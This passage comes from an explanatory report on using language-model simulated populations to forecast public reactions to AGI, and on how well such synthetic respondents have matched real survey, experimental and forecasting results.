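| Round 1, work matched | 277 | 300 | 123 | 300 |
| Round 2, ages matched | 288 | 312 | 116 | 284 |
| Round 2, work matched | 285 | 314 | 115 | 286 |

The method needs more than one round because matching the work totals upsets the age totals. After the first round there are 577 younger workers instead of 600. After the second there are 599, and further rounds close the gap.

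The totals now come from the census, but the link between age and work still comes from the survey. In the survey, the odds of working in an office were 30 to 20 for younger workers and 20 to 30 for older ones, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Multiplying a whole row or column by one number doesn't change that ratio, so the final table has it too. Multiplication also can't fill an empty cell, so if the survey had reached no older office workers, their number would stay at zero after any number of rounds.

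*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SocioVerse2, a system that automates this work. It draws on about 10 million stored profiles, most of them from users of the social networks X and RedNote. A language model inferred the users' traits, with human review. If no profile fits a cell, SocioVerse2 either creates an artificial person, labeled as such, or leaves the cell out and reports the gap. It can also generate a profile's missing trait from its other traits, which is easy but adds no new evidence about the person.

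In the office-work case, the table describes the workforce before the AI service arrives. A year later, some of the 400 office workers may have moved to other jobs or stopped looking for work. The modeler can keep the count at 400 or guess how many remain. There is also no census of beliefs about AI, although the Economic Innovation Group's survey found that beliefs explained far more of people's worry than demographic traits did. A modeler who wants the right mix of beliefs must take it from a survey and assume it will stay the same until AGI.

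### Step 2: Turn each row into a person

The table contains 115 older office workers for every 1,000 workers, and the language model needs a description of each. The simplest persona is a line of demographics, such as "You are a 52-year-old payroll clerk in Ohio." But the model was trained on a great deal of text that other people wrote about 52-year-old clerks, so it may produce a stereotype. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues for simulating research subjects, advises researchers to look beyond such prompts. Researchers can instead hint at a trait, for example with a name common among Black Americans, but people also associate such names with lower income.

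Personas are better when they include something the person said. In *APS*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with about 90,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and described each by 19 features drawn from their answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues went further, interviewing 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and using each transcript as that person's persona. According to Anthis and colleagues, this reduced the largest differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

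Interviews are hard to use for predicting responses to AGI because they predate it. If the payroll clerk gave her interview in 2026, the transcript contains her opinion of her bank's chatbot and perhaps her plan to retire at 62. The modeler must either assume that this still describes her after a machine has learned to do her job or edit the transcript. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding recent news articles to bring an old interview up to date, but for an event that hasn't happened, the modeler would have to invent the articles.

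### Step 3: Collect the answers

Researchers usually get answers by prompting, which means giving the language model the persona, the situation and the question as text. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, did this to simulate New York City during COVID-19. They told GPT-3.5 a person's age, sex, district and income, the number of new cases nearby, how long the pandemic had lasted and whether a stimulus payment had arrived, then asked whether the person would go to work. They instructed the model to answer yes or no, and not "It is unclear". In the office-work case, that format would force everyone who is unsure about a ban to take a side.

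Small differences in wording can change the results a great deal. Researchers can also ask the model to predict the person's answer as an expert would, instead of answering as that person. Anthis and colleagues suggest this to reduce answers that merely please the user.

The other approach is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a narrower set of data. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama on data from 160 psychological experiments, and it then predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models did. Fine-tuning makes the model's predictions depend less on general text and more on records of what people did. None of these records concerns AGI, so a modeler has to assume that people's reactions to AGI will resemble their behavior in experiments.

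The prompt has to specify details that the event leaves open, such as whether a clerk still has her job or lost it in March. That detail changes what "Would you back a ban on this service?" means to her, and the modeler decides how many clerks get each version of the prompt.

### Step 4: Let behavior change the environment

A survey ends when people have answered. In a simulation of social adaptation, their answers have consequences, and the consequences affect what they do next. SocioVerse2 expresses this in two equations:

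B = f(P, E)

E(t+1) = g(E(t), B(t))

P is the population, E its environment and B its behavior. The first equation follows the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that behavior depends on the person and the situation. The function f determines behavior from the population and its environment, and can be a language model, a fixed rule like Schelling's, or a mixture. The function g determines next month's environment from this month's environment and behavior.

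In each step, SocioVerse2 first applies any scheduled news or changes. Each simulated person then sees part of the environment and, by default, their last eight actions. Each person chooses an action, and the environment changes accordingly.

In a made-up version of the office-work case, AI does 20% of office work at the start. Firms want to raise that share by 10 points a month, but they reduce the increase by 1 point for every 10% of workers who support a ban. In the first month 30% support one, so AI's share rises by 7 points to 27%. The simulated workers see this, and in the second month support for a ban rises to 40%, so AI's share rises by 6 points to 33%.

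But firms that expect a ban might hurry to install the service before it becomes illegal. If support for a ban speeds them up by as much as it slowed them down before, AI's share reaches 33% after one month instead of two. Only the rule for firms has changed. That rule came from the modeler, not from a language model, and there are no data on how firms would behave in this situation.

This problem also occurs outside toy examples. Zhang and colleagues used SocioVerse2 to simulate residential segregation in Chicago, using a language model to determine where households would like to live. They also limited how many households could move. When they removed the limits on moving, segregation rose above the level in the census.

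### Step 5: Introduce the event and compare branches

To estimate what an event does, the researcher runs the simulation twice, once with it and once without. In SocioVerse2 the two runs share a past. The system replays the recorded actions up to the chosen month, applies the event in one branch only, and lets both continue. If Y is the quantity of interest, E′ the environment in the branch with the event and E the environment in the other, the estimated effect at time t is

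Δ(t) = Y(E′(t)) − Y(E(t))

If 53% of simulated office workers back a ban in the branch of the simulation where the AI service appears, and 22% do in the branch where it doesn't, the effect is 31 points. Researchers can't make this comparison in a real country, because it can't both have and not have AGI at the same time. Since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, researchers should run each branch several times to see how much of the 31 points is noise.

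An event in SocioVerse2 is either a broadcast, which gives some or all of the population a piece of news, or a numerical change, such as a cut in the number of payroll jobs. The modeler therefore has to describe AGI in these terms, and the simulated workers will know only what is in the description and the rules. If the description doesn't mention that an AI service makes embarrassing mistakes, or that a clerk's daughter uses it to cheat at school, those things don't happen in the simulation.

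The branch without AGI also needs assumptions. It could hold AI at today's level for a year or let it keep improving at its present rate, and the estimated effect will depend on this choice.

### How to simulate millions of people cheaply

Querying a language model for every person in every month soon becomes expensive, so modelers query it about types of people instead, which Chopra and colleagues call archetypes. Everyone whose prompt would be identical belongs to the same archetype. The modelers put each archetype's prompt to the model several times, and the share of "yes" answers becomes the probability the simulation uses to draw each person's action at random.

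If the model answers the question about a ban six times and three of the answers are yes, each of the 285 younger office workers in the fitted table has a 50% chance of supporting it. The table's four cells would need 24 queries in total, whether they represent a thousand workers or a hundred million. Chopra and colleagues used this method to obtain a weekly decision for each of 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers with only about 400 queries.

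They asked three times per archetype, so each estimated probability could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. In their tests, GPT-3.5 did noticeably better when they asked more times.

Archetypes require few model queries because they leave out most of a person. Adding ten yes-or-no beliefs about AI to the four cells would produce up to 4,096 archetypes, and if each persona contains a real interview, every person needs a separate archetype. A modeler of reactions to AGI would probably want those beliefs, so archetypes will reduce queries by less than the New York figure suggests. SocioVerse2's simulation of Chicago falls in between. It needed 241 archetypes for 2.65 million residents, but a full run took about 275,000 queries because residents' circumstances differed by neighborhood and changed as they moved.

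Zheng and colleagues developed a more flexible method to simulate public opinion after an imaginary chemical attack on a subway. In each round, the language model answers for a changing set of representative people, or prototypes. It also answers directly for some very unusual people. Everyone else gets a weighted mixture of the answers from the most similar prototypes. To check these estimates, the method has the model answer for a sample of the people whose answers were estimated. If the model chooses an option for them 3 percentage points more often than estimated, for example, the method raises the total for that option to compensate.

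A full simulation of 10 million people over eight rounds would take 80 million language model queries. The prototype method used about 210,000, or 381 times fewer. Zheng and colleagues measured its accuracy by comparing it with simulations in which the model answers for everyone, and they state that they do not claim these simulations show how real people behave. If the model is wrong about people, a method that matches the full simulation perfectly will repeat its mistakes.

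*Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes OpenCity, a system that also groups people with similar profiles and simulates them in batches.

### The case for simulated people

Proponents argue first that simulation can answer questions about shocks that nobody can test in a real experiment. A labor ministry can't give AI office workers to half the country and withhold them from the other half. Lee (2026) points out in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, that estimates from historical data are tied to the institutions and technology of their time. With simulation, researchers can place people in a future that hasn't arrived. Chopra and colleagues used a similar approach to ask what would have happened if the Delta wave of COVID-19 had come when New Yorkers were more tired of the pandemic. They simulated this by adding 30 weeks to the pandemic's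 stated length in the prompt.

They also argue that such models can address the Lucas critique, because the simulated people can adapt to a new policy. But Lee warns that the simulated people's behavior may reflect the quirks of the language model rather than the population. Lee regards simulation as a complement to existing methods, useful for generating and stress-testing hypotheses.

Simulations can also be used to explore "what if" questions. Jonas, Echo and colleagues worry in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* that planners fix on a single storyline about AI, such as China smuggling chips from the United States, and neglect the possibility that China behaves well and another country becomes the threat. A simulation would let planners change one assumption at a time and follow the consequences for workers, companies and governments.

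Another argument for synthetic populations is that surveys miss people who refuse to take part or are hard to find, and representative samples are expensive. Anthis and colleagues hope that simulation could help with all of these problems. Researchers can also ask synthetic respondents many follow-up questions without losing them partway through. However, simulated answers are hardest to check for the people who refuse surveys.

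Speed and cost matter more to governments than one might expect. Hradec and colleagues note that the European Commission usually relies on expert judgment, and only rarely on experiments, to assess how people would take up a proposed policy. Even a crude simulation might reveal something that a few experts would miss. Governments have begun to try the technology. MIT Media Lab's *new paper on limits of agency at aamas 2025* describes a simulation of New Zealand's 5 million citizens, built with the country's Environmental Science and Research institute to help prepare for bird flu. Supporters of such large simulations argue that some effects of people's interactions appear only at full scale.

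Anthis and colleagues make the most careful case for simulations. They name five challenges that simulations must meet and argue that all five are tractable.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Answers are too much alike | Interviews in the prompt; more variation in training |
| Bias | Answers are wrong for particular groups | Richer, less explicit descriptions of people |
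| Sycophancy | Answers are too agreeable | Less training as a helpful assistant; asking for an expert's prediction |
| Alienness | Answers look human but arise in a nonhuman way | Modeling people's underlying traits; studying the model's internal workings |
| Generalization | Answers fail in unfamiliar situations | Modeling underlying traits; repeated testing as AI improves |

A simple game illustrates the lack of diversity. Two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player who chooses exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra points. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17. The language models in one study almost always chose 19 or 20.

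Making a model fairer can make its simulations less accurate. For example, about 90% of the chief executives of the largest American companies are men, so a model that portrays half of them as women is inaccurate. Bias can also cause errors, as when a model portrays most American pharmacists as men, although about 60% are women.

The claim that these problems are tractable is plausible for the first four. For example, researchers can measure how much human answers vary, change the prompt, and see whether the simulated answers vary more. The same method works for generalization if researchers can also test the unfamiliar situation on people, as they can with a new experiment. It doesn't work for AGI, however much models have improved since Anthis and colleagues wrote, because there are no real responses to compare with.

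Anthis and colleagues currently recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one.

### Simulations of society under AI so far

Few researchers have tried to simulate how AI will change society. In early 2025, *Agency in the Age of AI* reported no known use of agent-based models to study the harms of generative AI. The attempts described below deal mostly with work and wages, and none predicts how the public would respond to AGI.

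Aparicio, Aparicio and colleagues (2024) used equations instead of a language model in *Predicting the Impact of Generative AI Using an Agent-Based Model*. Their model contains individuals who acquire education and skills, businesses that adopt AI, and a government that regulates it. They ran it 100 times with 100,000 agents. In these runs, AI adoption grew steadily, regulation followed with a delay, and employment fell and then leveled off.

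The equations explain much of this. If A is the level of adoption, S the level of skills and R the level of regulation, then

rate of change of A = γ × (1 − A) × S

rate of change of R = δ × (A − R)

where γ and δ are positive constants. Adoption can only rise, because nothing on the right of the first equation is ever negative. Regulation moves toward the level of adoption, so if it starts lower, it lags behind. The model also makes the demand for labor proportional to 1 − A, so every increase in adoption reduces demand. Aparicio and colleagues suggest that safety nets may be what keeps employment from falling further, but their equations don't include any. They compared the results with earlier literature, which shows that their assumptions are conventional.

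Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, simulated 1,000 Chinese workers over five years. Each year a language model read a description of each worker and chose whether those with jobs would learn new skills, change occupation, stay in their job or quit. Rules then determined the consequences. Learning AI skills raised a worker's pay by 21%, a failed attempt lowered it by 5%, and staying in a job highly exposed to AI cut it by 25%.

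By the fifth year, the average wage of the top tenth had risen from 5.3 to 7.7 times that of the bottom tenth. The gap also widened with three other language models, to between 8.8 and 9.8 times. The widening therefore doesn't depend on one model, but all four ran under the same rules.

In a further test, Hu and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times with AI's effects switched on and off, and with either the language model's choices or random ones. They reported the ratio of top to bottom wages.

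| Who chooses | AI effects on | AI effects off |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Random choice | 5.7 | 5.8 |

When choices were random, AI made almost no difference. When the language model chose, the gap widened to 6.4 even without AI. If these runs also started near 5.3, more than half of the increase came from how the model's choices combined with the pay rules rather than from AI.

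Some of those rules have little evidence behind them. Workers in highly exposed jobs had a 54% chance of changing occupation or quitting, but that figure comes from an estimate of the share of Chinese jobs that AI could replace over the coming decades, not of a worker's chance of leaving. The model also has no employers or vacancies, so the number of managers grew from 97 to 139 in the main run without any firm deciding it needed more.

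Hu and colleagues checked the starting population against official statistics. Its shares by age and occupation were within 5 percentage points of the official figures, and its wages were within 5%. The researchers had no real data for the five years that followed, and they describe their results as evidence about a mechanism, not as a validated forecast of wages in China.

The "decision engine" that Jonas and colleagues propose comes closer to simulating full social adaptation. They plan a virtual town of 200 to 400 simulated people, based on interviews, who would live through several years of AI. To show what the output might look like, they describe two societies of 5,000 people. In the more equal one, inequality falls and people work shorter weeks. In the other, mass displacement leads to a populist movement against AI. The examples include precise figures, such as a 32% fall in social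 cohesion, but according to a note above them, these don't come from real simulations.

Jonas and colleagues intend to test the engine on historical episodes first. One is the Corrupted Blood incident of 2005, when a programming error let a disease spread among players of the online game World of Warcraft. Some players rushed in to heal others, some stayed away and some infected people on purpose. The incident shows how real people responded to something the game's designers hadn't planned, although their characters could come back to life after dying.

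## How closely synthetic respondents match people on known questions

Researchers have often compared simulated answers with those of real people. Some studies find that language models predict people about as well as experts do, while others find that the models do no better than a table of averages. Most of these findings are compatible because the studies measured different things and compared the models with different alternatives.

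### Votes and interviews

Argyle and colleagues, who introduced "silicon samples" in 2023, wrote a short life story for each real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, using the person's race, age, party, ideology and other recorded traits. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. Its completions put Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. Donald Trump's share was 43.2% in GPT-3's completions and 47.7% among respondents in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% respectively in 2020.

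These are good results for an early language model, but votes are easy to predict. The life stories included party and ideology, and anyone who knows that an American is a conservative Republican can guess that person's vote correctly about nine times in ten. To show that a language model adds something, a study has to compare the model's predictions with this kind of guess.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues set a harder test in 2024 with the 1,052 Americans they had interviewed. Participants answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which tracks American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers from the interview transcript and got about 69% right. The participants themselves repeated only about 81% of their answers, because people change their minds or tick a different box. Park and colleagues divided one figure by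 the other:

69% / 81% ≈ 0.85

People often quote this ratio as "85% accuracy", although the model got nearly a third of the answers wrong. It is a sensible measure because we shouldn't expect a simulation to match people much better than they match themselves, but it can exceed 1. For example, someone who has an 80% chance of saying "yes" each time will give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A predictor that always chooses "yes" will be right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18.

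A more informative comparison within the study is with the model given only demographic facts. Its ratio was 0.71, so the interviews raised the ratio by 0.14. The simulated people matched real people less closely in economic games about dividing and risking money, where a similar ratio, based on correlations, was 0.66.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments, in which researchers show different people different messages and compare their answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the source of the 0.85 correlation that Miller described. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects in total. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a sample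 of Americans under each condition, then subtracted one condition's average from another's to predict each effect.

GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.90 with the results of studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so it could not have memorized those results. Its predictions were also at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained strong, and several models that anyone can download also did well. The correlation was lower for a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), but GPT-4 still did about as well there as pooled forecasts from experts. The published version also reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. Bickley,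 an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says its estimates were about twice the actual size, and notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than either alone.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology and management experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the 618 main effects but only 47% of the 138 interactions, where a treatment's effect depends on other conditions. Only about a fifth of its confidence intervals included the original effect size. Where the original study had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a statistically significant one 71.6% of the time. Testing policies on simulated respondents might therefore make many ineffective policies appear to work.

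Models newer than GPT-4 (2023) still have the problem. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, against twenty sets of human data. One data set contains 24 comparisons in which people rated a policy argument that came from different messengers. Changing the messenger moved real ratings by an average of 0.52 points on a 0–10 scale. The models' average errors ranged from 0.23 to 1.10 points, and for several models the error was as large as the effect itself. Some predicted effects were in the wrong direction.

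### A high correlation with large errors

Predictions can correlate at 0.85 with the truth and still be this far off, because doubling every predicted effect leaves a correlation unchanged. More generally, if

predicted effect = a + b × real effect

then the correlation is exactly 1 for any a and any positive b. The correlation between effects also leaves out the starting level, because subtracting one condition from another removes it.

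In a made-up example for the office-work case, researchers describe five versions of the event and ask who would back a ban.

| Version of the event | Real support | Simulated support | Real change | Simulated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 41% | 53% | | |
| The service costs half the wage | 37% | 45% | −4 | −8 |
| Laid-off workers get a year's pay | 31% | 33% | −10 | −20 |
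| The service often makes mistakes | 43% | 57% | +2 | +4 |
| A union campaigns for the ban | 47% | 65% | +6 | +12 |

The two columns of changes have a correlation of 1, yet the simulated shares are wrong by 11 points on average. A ministry using the simulation to find which measure would most reduce support for a ban would correctly choose the year's pay, but in three of the five versions it would be wrong about whether a majority would demand a ban.

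If researchers know that a model predicts effects twice as large as the real ones, they can halve its predictions. This correction, like the one for hypothetical bias, may not hold for predictions about AGI.

### Against a table of averages

Instead of simulating a 52-year-old woman in Ohio, a researcher can look up what women like her usually answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared language models with a table of these usual answers. They built the table from half of the real respondents and tested it on a sample of the other half, using ten questions from the GSS and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Two Claude models and two Llama models tried to predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits.

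On the GSS questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model tied with it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model 27.7%. The models were still behind when Chen and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, and larger models didn't reliably close the gap.

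The comparison was arguably unfair to the models, because the table contained thousands of real answers to the very question under test and the models received none. Researchers usually turn to simulation when they have no such table, as with AGI, but the lack of a better method doesn't make a language model more accurate.

The same models matched the overall share of people giving each answer far better than they matched individuals' answers, particularly when Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for each possible answer. On the GSS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of mismatch that runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave one answer per person, but only from 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave probabilities. The format of the question can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

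Matching the share of people who give each answer, one question at a time, is also a weak test. Chidichimo and colleagues showed this with two simulated populations that used no language model. For the first, a program drew each answer to a personality questionnaire at random from the real distribution for that question. The shares necessarily matched closely, but the correlations between personality traits were off by 0.17 on average. For the second, the program also imitated the links between questions, and the error fell to 0.04. The first population would pass many published tests of synthetic respondents, even though nobody in it has a consistent personality.

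Language models can beat simple statistical methods on some tasks. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on more than 12 million published survey results for groups such as young women or people with degrees, from about 40 European countries. The model takes the national result for a question and predicts how a group's result will differ from it. Imam compared it with three simpler methods on 278 questions it had not seen, almost all from surveys it had trained on. Errors are average TVDs, in percentage points.

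| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Assume the group matches the national result | 5.56 |
| Add the group's last known gap from the national result | 5.54 |
| Add the group's typical gap on earlier questions | 5.09 |
| Language model | 4.49 |

The language model's error was 12% lower than that of the best simple statistical method, a real but modest improvement of about half a percentage point. On a separate set of opinion questions, the model got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, against 77% for the same method. Imam's company sells a simulation platform based on the model.

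Every method in the table starts from the true national result, so the errors reflect only mistakes in estimating how groups differ from it. Without that result, errors can be many times larger. On the personality questions that Chidichimo and colleagues used, the most accurate of the nine models had an average TVD of 38 points.

The starting figure also mattered in Imam, where a model predicted how passengers would react to a European transit authority's plan to close part of a metro line for several months. When given a conventional transport estimate to start from, the model predicted that 11.8% would drive, travel less or change their travel times. Without one, it predicted that 45% would change their behavior, and the length of the delay made almost no difference. The closure hasn't happened, so nobody knows which figure is closer. For the response to AGI, there is neither a national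 result nor a conventional estimate to start from.

### Groups that differ too much

In 2026, the Pew Research Center tested synthetic surveys against its own polls of Americans. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A further chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

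Chen and colleagues put numbers on this exaggeration. They calculated the share of the variation in answers that a person's group explains, which statisticians write as η² (eta squared):

η² = variation between groups / total variation

η² is the share of the variation in people's answers that their group explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in one simulation they explained about 67%. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for real people and 60 to 69% for simulated ones.

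A simulation can exaggerate in this way and still get the overall share right. In the earlier example, 50% of clerical staff and 20% of managers would back a ban, which comes to 41% of all office workers. If a simulation puts the two groups at 56% and 6%, overall support is still 41%, but η² rises from 8% to 22% and the gap grows from 30 points to 50. Chen and colleagues found that the models they tested inflated such gaps two to four times. The models also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50 to 72% of cases, depending on the model and survey.

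A likely reason is that a demographic persona contains little besides demographics. If two simulated people differ only in age and politics, any difference in their answers has to come from those traits or from chance. Real people also differ in other ways that can affect their answers, such as their friends, their debts and any bad experiences with banks.

It's hard to predict which groups a simulation will get wrong. Pew reported large errors for Republicans and Black adults, but Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted experimental effects somewhat more accurately for white and Republican samples. Both can be true, since a model may misjudge how many Republicans hold a view and still predict how a message will change it. A researcher who has checked a model's estimates of current opinion therefore can't assume that its predictions of experimental effects are accurate, or the reverse.

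### People who vary too little

Simulated people within each group tend to be too alike. Pew found that nearly all synthetic respondents gave the same answer to some questions on which real people were more divided.

A model can predict individual answers as well as possible and still get the overall share wrong, even if it is given the real shares. Suppose 60% of 52-year-old payroll clerks back a ban, and a model gives each simulated clerk the most likely answer. It will be right about 60% of real clerks, the best anyone could do without knowing more about them, but 100% of the simulated clerks will back the ban. If the model instead draws each clerk's answer at random with a 60% chance of "yes", the overall share will be right, but it will match individuals only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so a researcher can't maximize both kinds of accuracy at once.

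Companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and this training makes the problem worse. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) argues that it favors common and socially acceptable answers over unusual ones, and cites evidence that it makes a model's output less varied. Standard answers are useful to a customer asking about a tax form, but a pollster also needs to hear unusual views.

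Simulated people are also too consistent. Chidichimo and colleagues compared their nine models with humans on several checks of this kind:

| What the respondents did | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer when a personality question appeared twice | about 73% | 54% to 99%; seven of nine above the human figure |
| Gave the same answer when the wording changed but the meaning did not | about 85% | 100% for eight models, about 90% for the ninth |
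| Believed a claim less at some point as the stated agreement among scientists rose | about 48% | none |

The human behavior in the last row is probably often a mistake, but a simulation of people has to include their mistakes. If half the public reacts erratically to expert consensus, a simulated population that always moves toward the experts will make a government information campaign look more effective than it would be.

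Synthetic respondents also leave out extreme answers that real people give. On one 0-to-10 question about immigration, real British respondents used all eleven positions, but GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. Strikes and protest movements tend to begin with people who hold extreme views, so a simulation that leaves these people out could get average opinion about AGI right but miss the start of a campaign to ban it.

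Lack of variety also helps to explain the exaggerated effects. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d:

d = difference between two averages / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are. Suppose a message raises average support among real people by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation of 2.5. Then d is 0.2. If a simulation shows the same rise but a standard deviation of only 0.5, d is 1.0. The message then looks five times as powerful, even though the simulated change in the average is correct.

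Ye and colleagues trained a model called Chiron partly to restore this missing variety. The individual answers from most experiments aren't public, so they constructed artificial respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects of 63 experiments. They then tested Chiron on 15 experiments left out of its training, and it got the direction of effects right 90.5% of the time. For the 25 effects whose size they could compare, its average error in d was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models.

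That is a large improvement over the general-purpose models, but those models performed poorly. An error of 1.25 is bigger than most effects in social science, so guessing that every treatment did nothing would probably have been more accurate. Chiron's average error is about the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect (a d of 0.2). Chiron also predicted individuals' choices with an average accuracy of about 50%, compared with 39 to 42% for the other models. Its success suggests that the lack of variety comes partly from how companies train chatbots, and that researchers can reduce it when they have real distributions to train on.

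### Fuller descriptions of each person

Park's results suggest that simulations should improve with more information about each person. Later studies have found smaller and less reliable gains. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a language model received each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions and then predicted that person's answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and those of their "digital twins" was only about 0.2. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same model without any information about the person.

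Chidichimo and colleagues compared several kinds of description for the same 430 people, scoring errors from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 1. Adding earlier survey answers and a structured summary of what people had written about themselves to demographics reduced the error by about 0.04 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 0.03 for Claude Opus 5. The error rose by about 0.01 for a model from Mistral, although unanswered questions make that result somewhat uncertain. For Llama 4 Scout, people's original self-descriptions made predictions worse, while summaries of them seemed to help a little.

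These results don't directly contradict Park's, because the studies asked different questions and Park and colleagues conducted long interviews about people's lives, which may capture things that a questionnaire misses. But a longer persona isn't necessarily better, so researchers have to test the specific model with the specific description they plan to use. For today's opinions, this takes a few days.

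### Unfamiliar questions

Language models should do best on subjects people have written a lot about. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, note that accuracy falls where training data on a topic or a population are scarce. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this pattern, since the models tied with the table of averages on American attitudes but fell far behind it on questions about values from 63 countries.

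An experiment can be new even when its subject is familiar, so the high correlation for unpublished experiments doesn't show that language models can predict responses to new subjects. A model trained on thousands of arguments about vaccines or taxes has a good basis for predicting the effect of one more message about them. Bickley limits the finding to text-based American survey experiments like those in the archive, and expects more trouble with emerging issues and fast-moving events.

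Imam's tests show how much accuracy can depend on familiar material. The European model did well on new questions from surveys it had trained on. On questions whose wording appeared nowhere in its training data, its average error was 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. Imam also tested 2,145 results from surveys that began after the release of the European model's underlying language model. Most of them repeated old questions. The European model was more accurate than the statistical method that used typical gaps, but less accurate than adding each group's last known gap to the new national result. Public opinion usually changes slowly, so it is hard to predict more accurately than the last survey does while conditions stay roughly the same.

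Synthetic respondents can fall short even on heavily polled subjects. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls did worse than ordinary polling averages in those elections. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

In the office-work case, a language model can easily produce plausible opinions about AI and jobs because the internet is full of them. But almost all of the opinions online come from people who still had their jobs when they wrote, or who had lost them for reasons other than AI.

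### Answers and conduct

Nearly all of these studies compare simulated answers with human answers. Kutzner and colleagues object that clients usually want to know what people will do. To their knowledge, researchers have checked synthetic samples against behavior only in laboratory tasks and economic games, and people's choices in such games are only moderately related to what they do elsewhere.

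Because people often don't do what they say, a simulation could match every survey answer and still get behavior wrong. Kutzner and colleagues expect simulated people to behave, at best, as if everyone did what they said. Early evidence from a 2026 study by Choi and colleagues supports this. Simulated people's belief in a message almost perfectly predicted whether they would share it, while the connection was moderate in humans.

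One proposal is to measure the gap between what people say they will do and what they then do, in both real and simulated populations. For example, suppose that 40% of real office workers say they would join a strike and 10% do. If 40% of simulated workers say so and 38% then strike in the simulation, the survey answers match but the simulated strike is almost four times too large. Researchers could run this check today on strikes over pay if they had records of what each worker said beforehand and who later walked out.

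## How well reactions to new events have been predicted

Most comparisons of simulated and real people concern opinions people already hold, or messages about familiar subjects. Forecasting the response to AGI requires a harder test, in which the forecaster must predict how people reacted to an event without any information about their reactions. Researchers have tested social scientists, a language model from before the pandemic and several newer simulations in this way, with mixed results.

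### Social scientists in the first year of COVID-19

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) asked researchers to predict how American society would change during the first year of the pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams received monthly data from January 2017 to March 2020 on 12 measures, including support for each party, political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast for the next 12 months.

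To compare errors across measures, the organizers used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average size of the forecast's errors / average month-to-month change in the earlier data

If support for a ban on the AI office service had usually moved by 2 points a month, and a forecast missed by 6 points on average, the forecast's MASE would be 3. A score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was poor, because the formula compares errors in forecasts covering up to a year of the pandemic with one-month changes in calmer times. The scores of simple methods over the same months are a more informative comparison. The organizers tried three: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which adds randomly chosen past changes to the latest figure.

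The average team forecast beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, people's stated views about gender and careers. The organizers also gave the data to 802 members of the public. The scientists were more accurate than the public on only four of the 12 measures.

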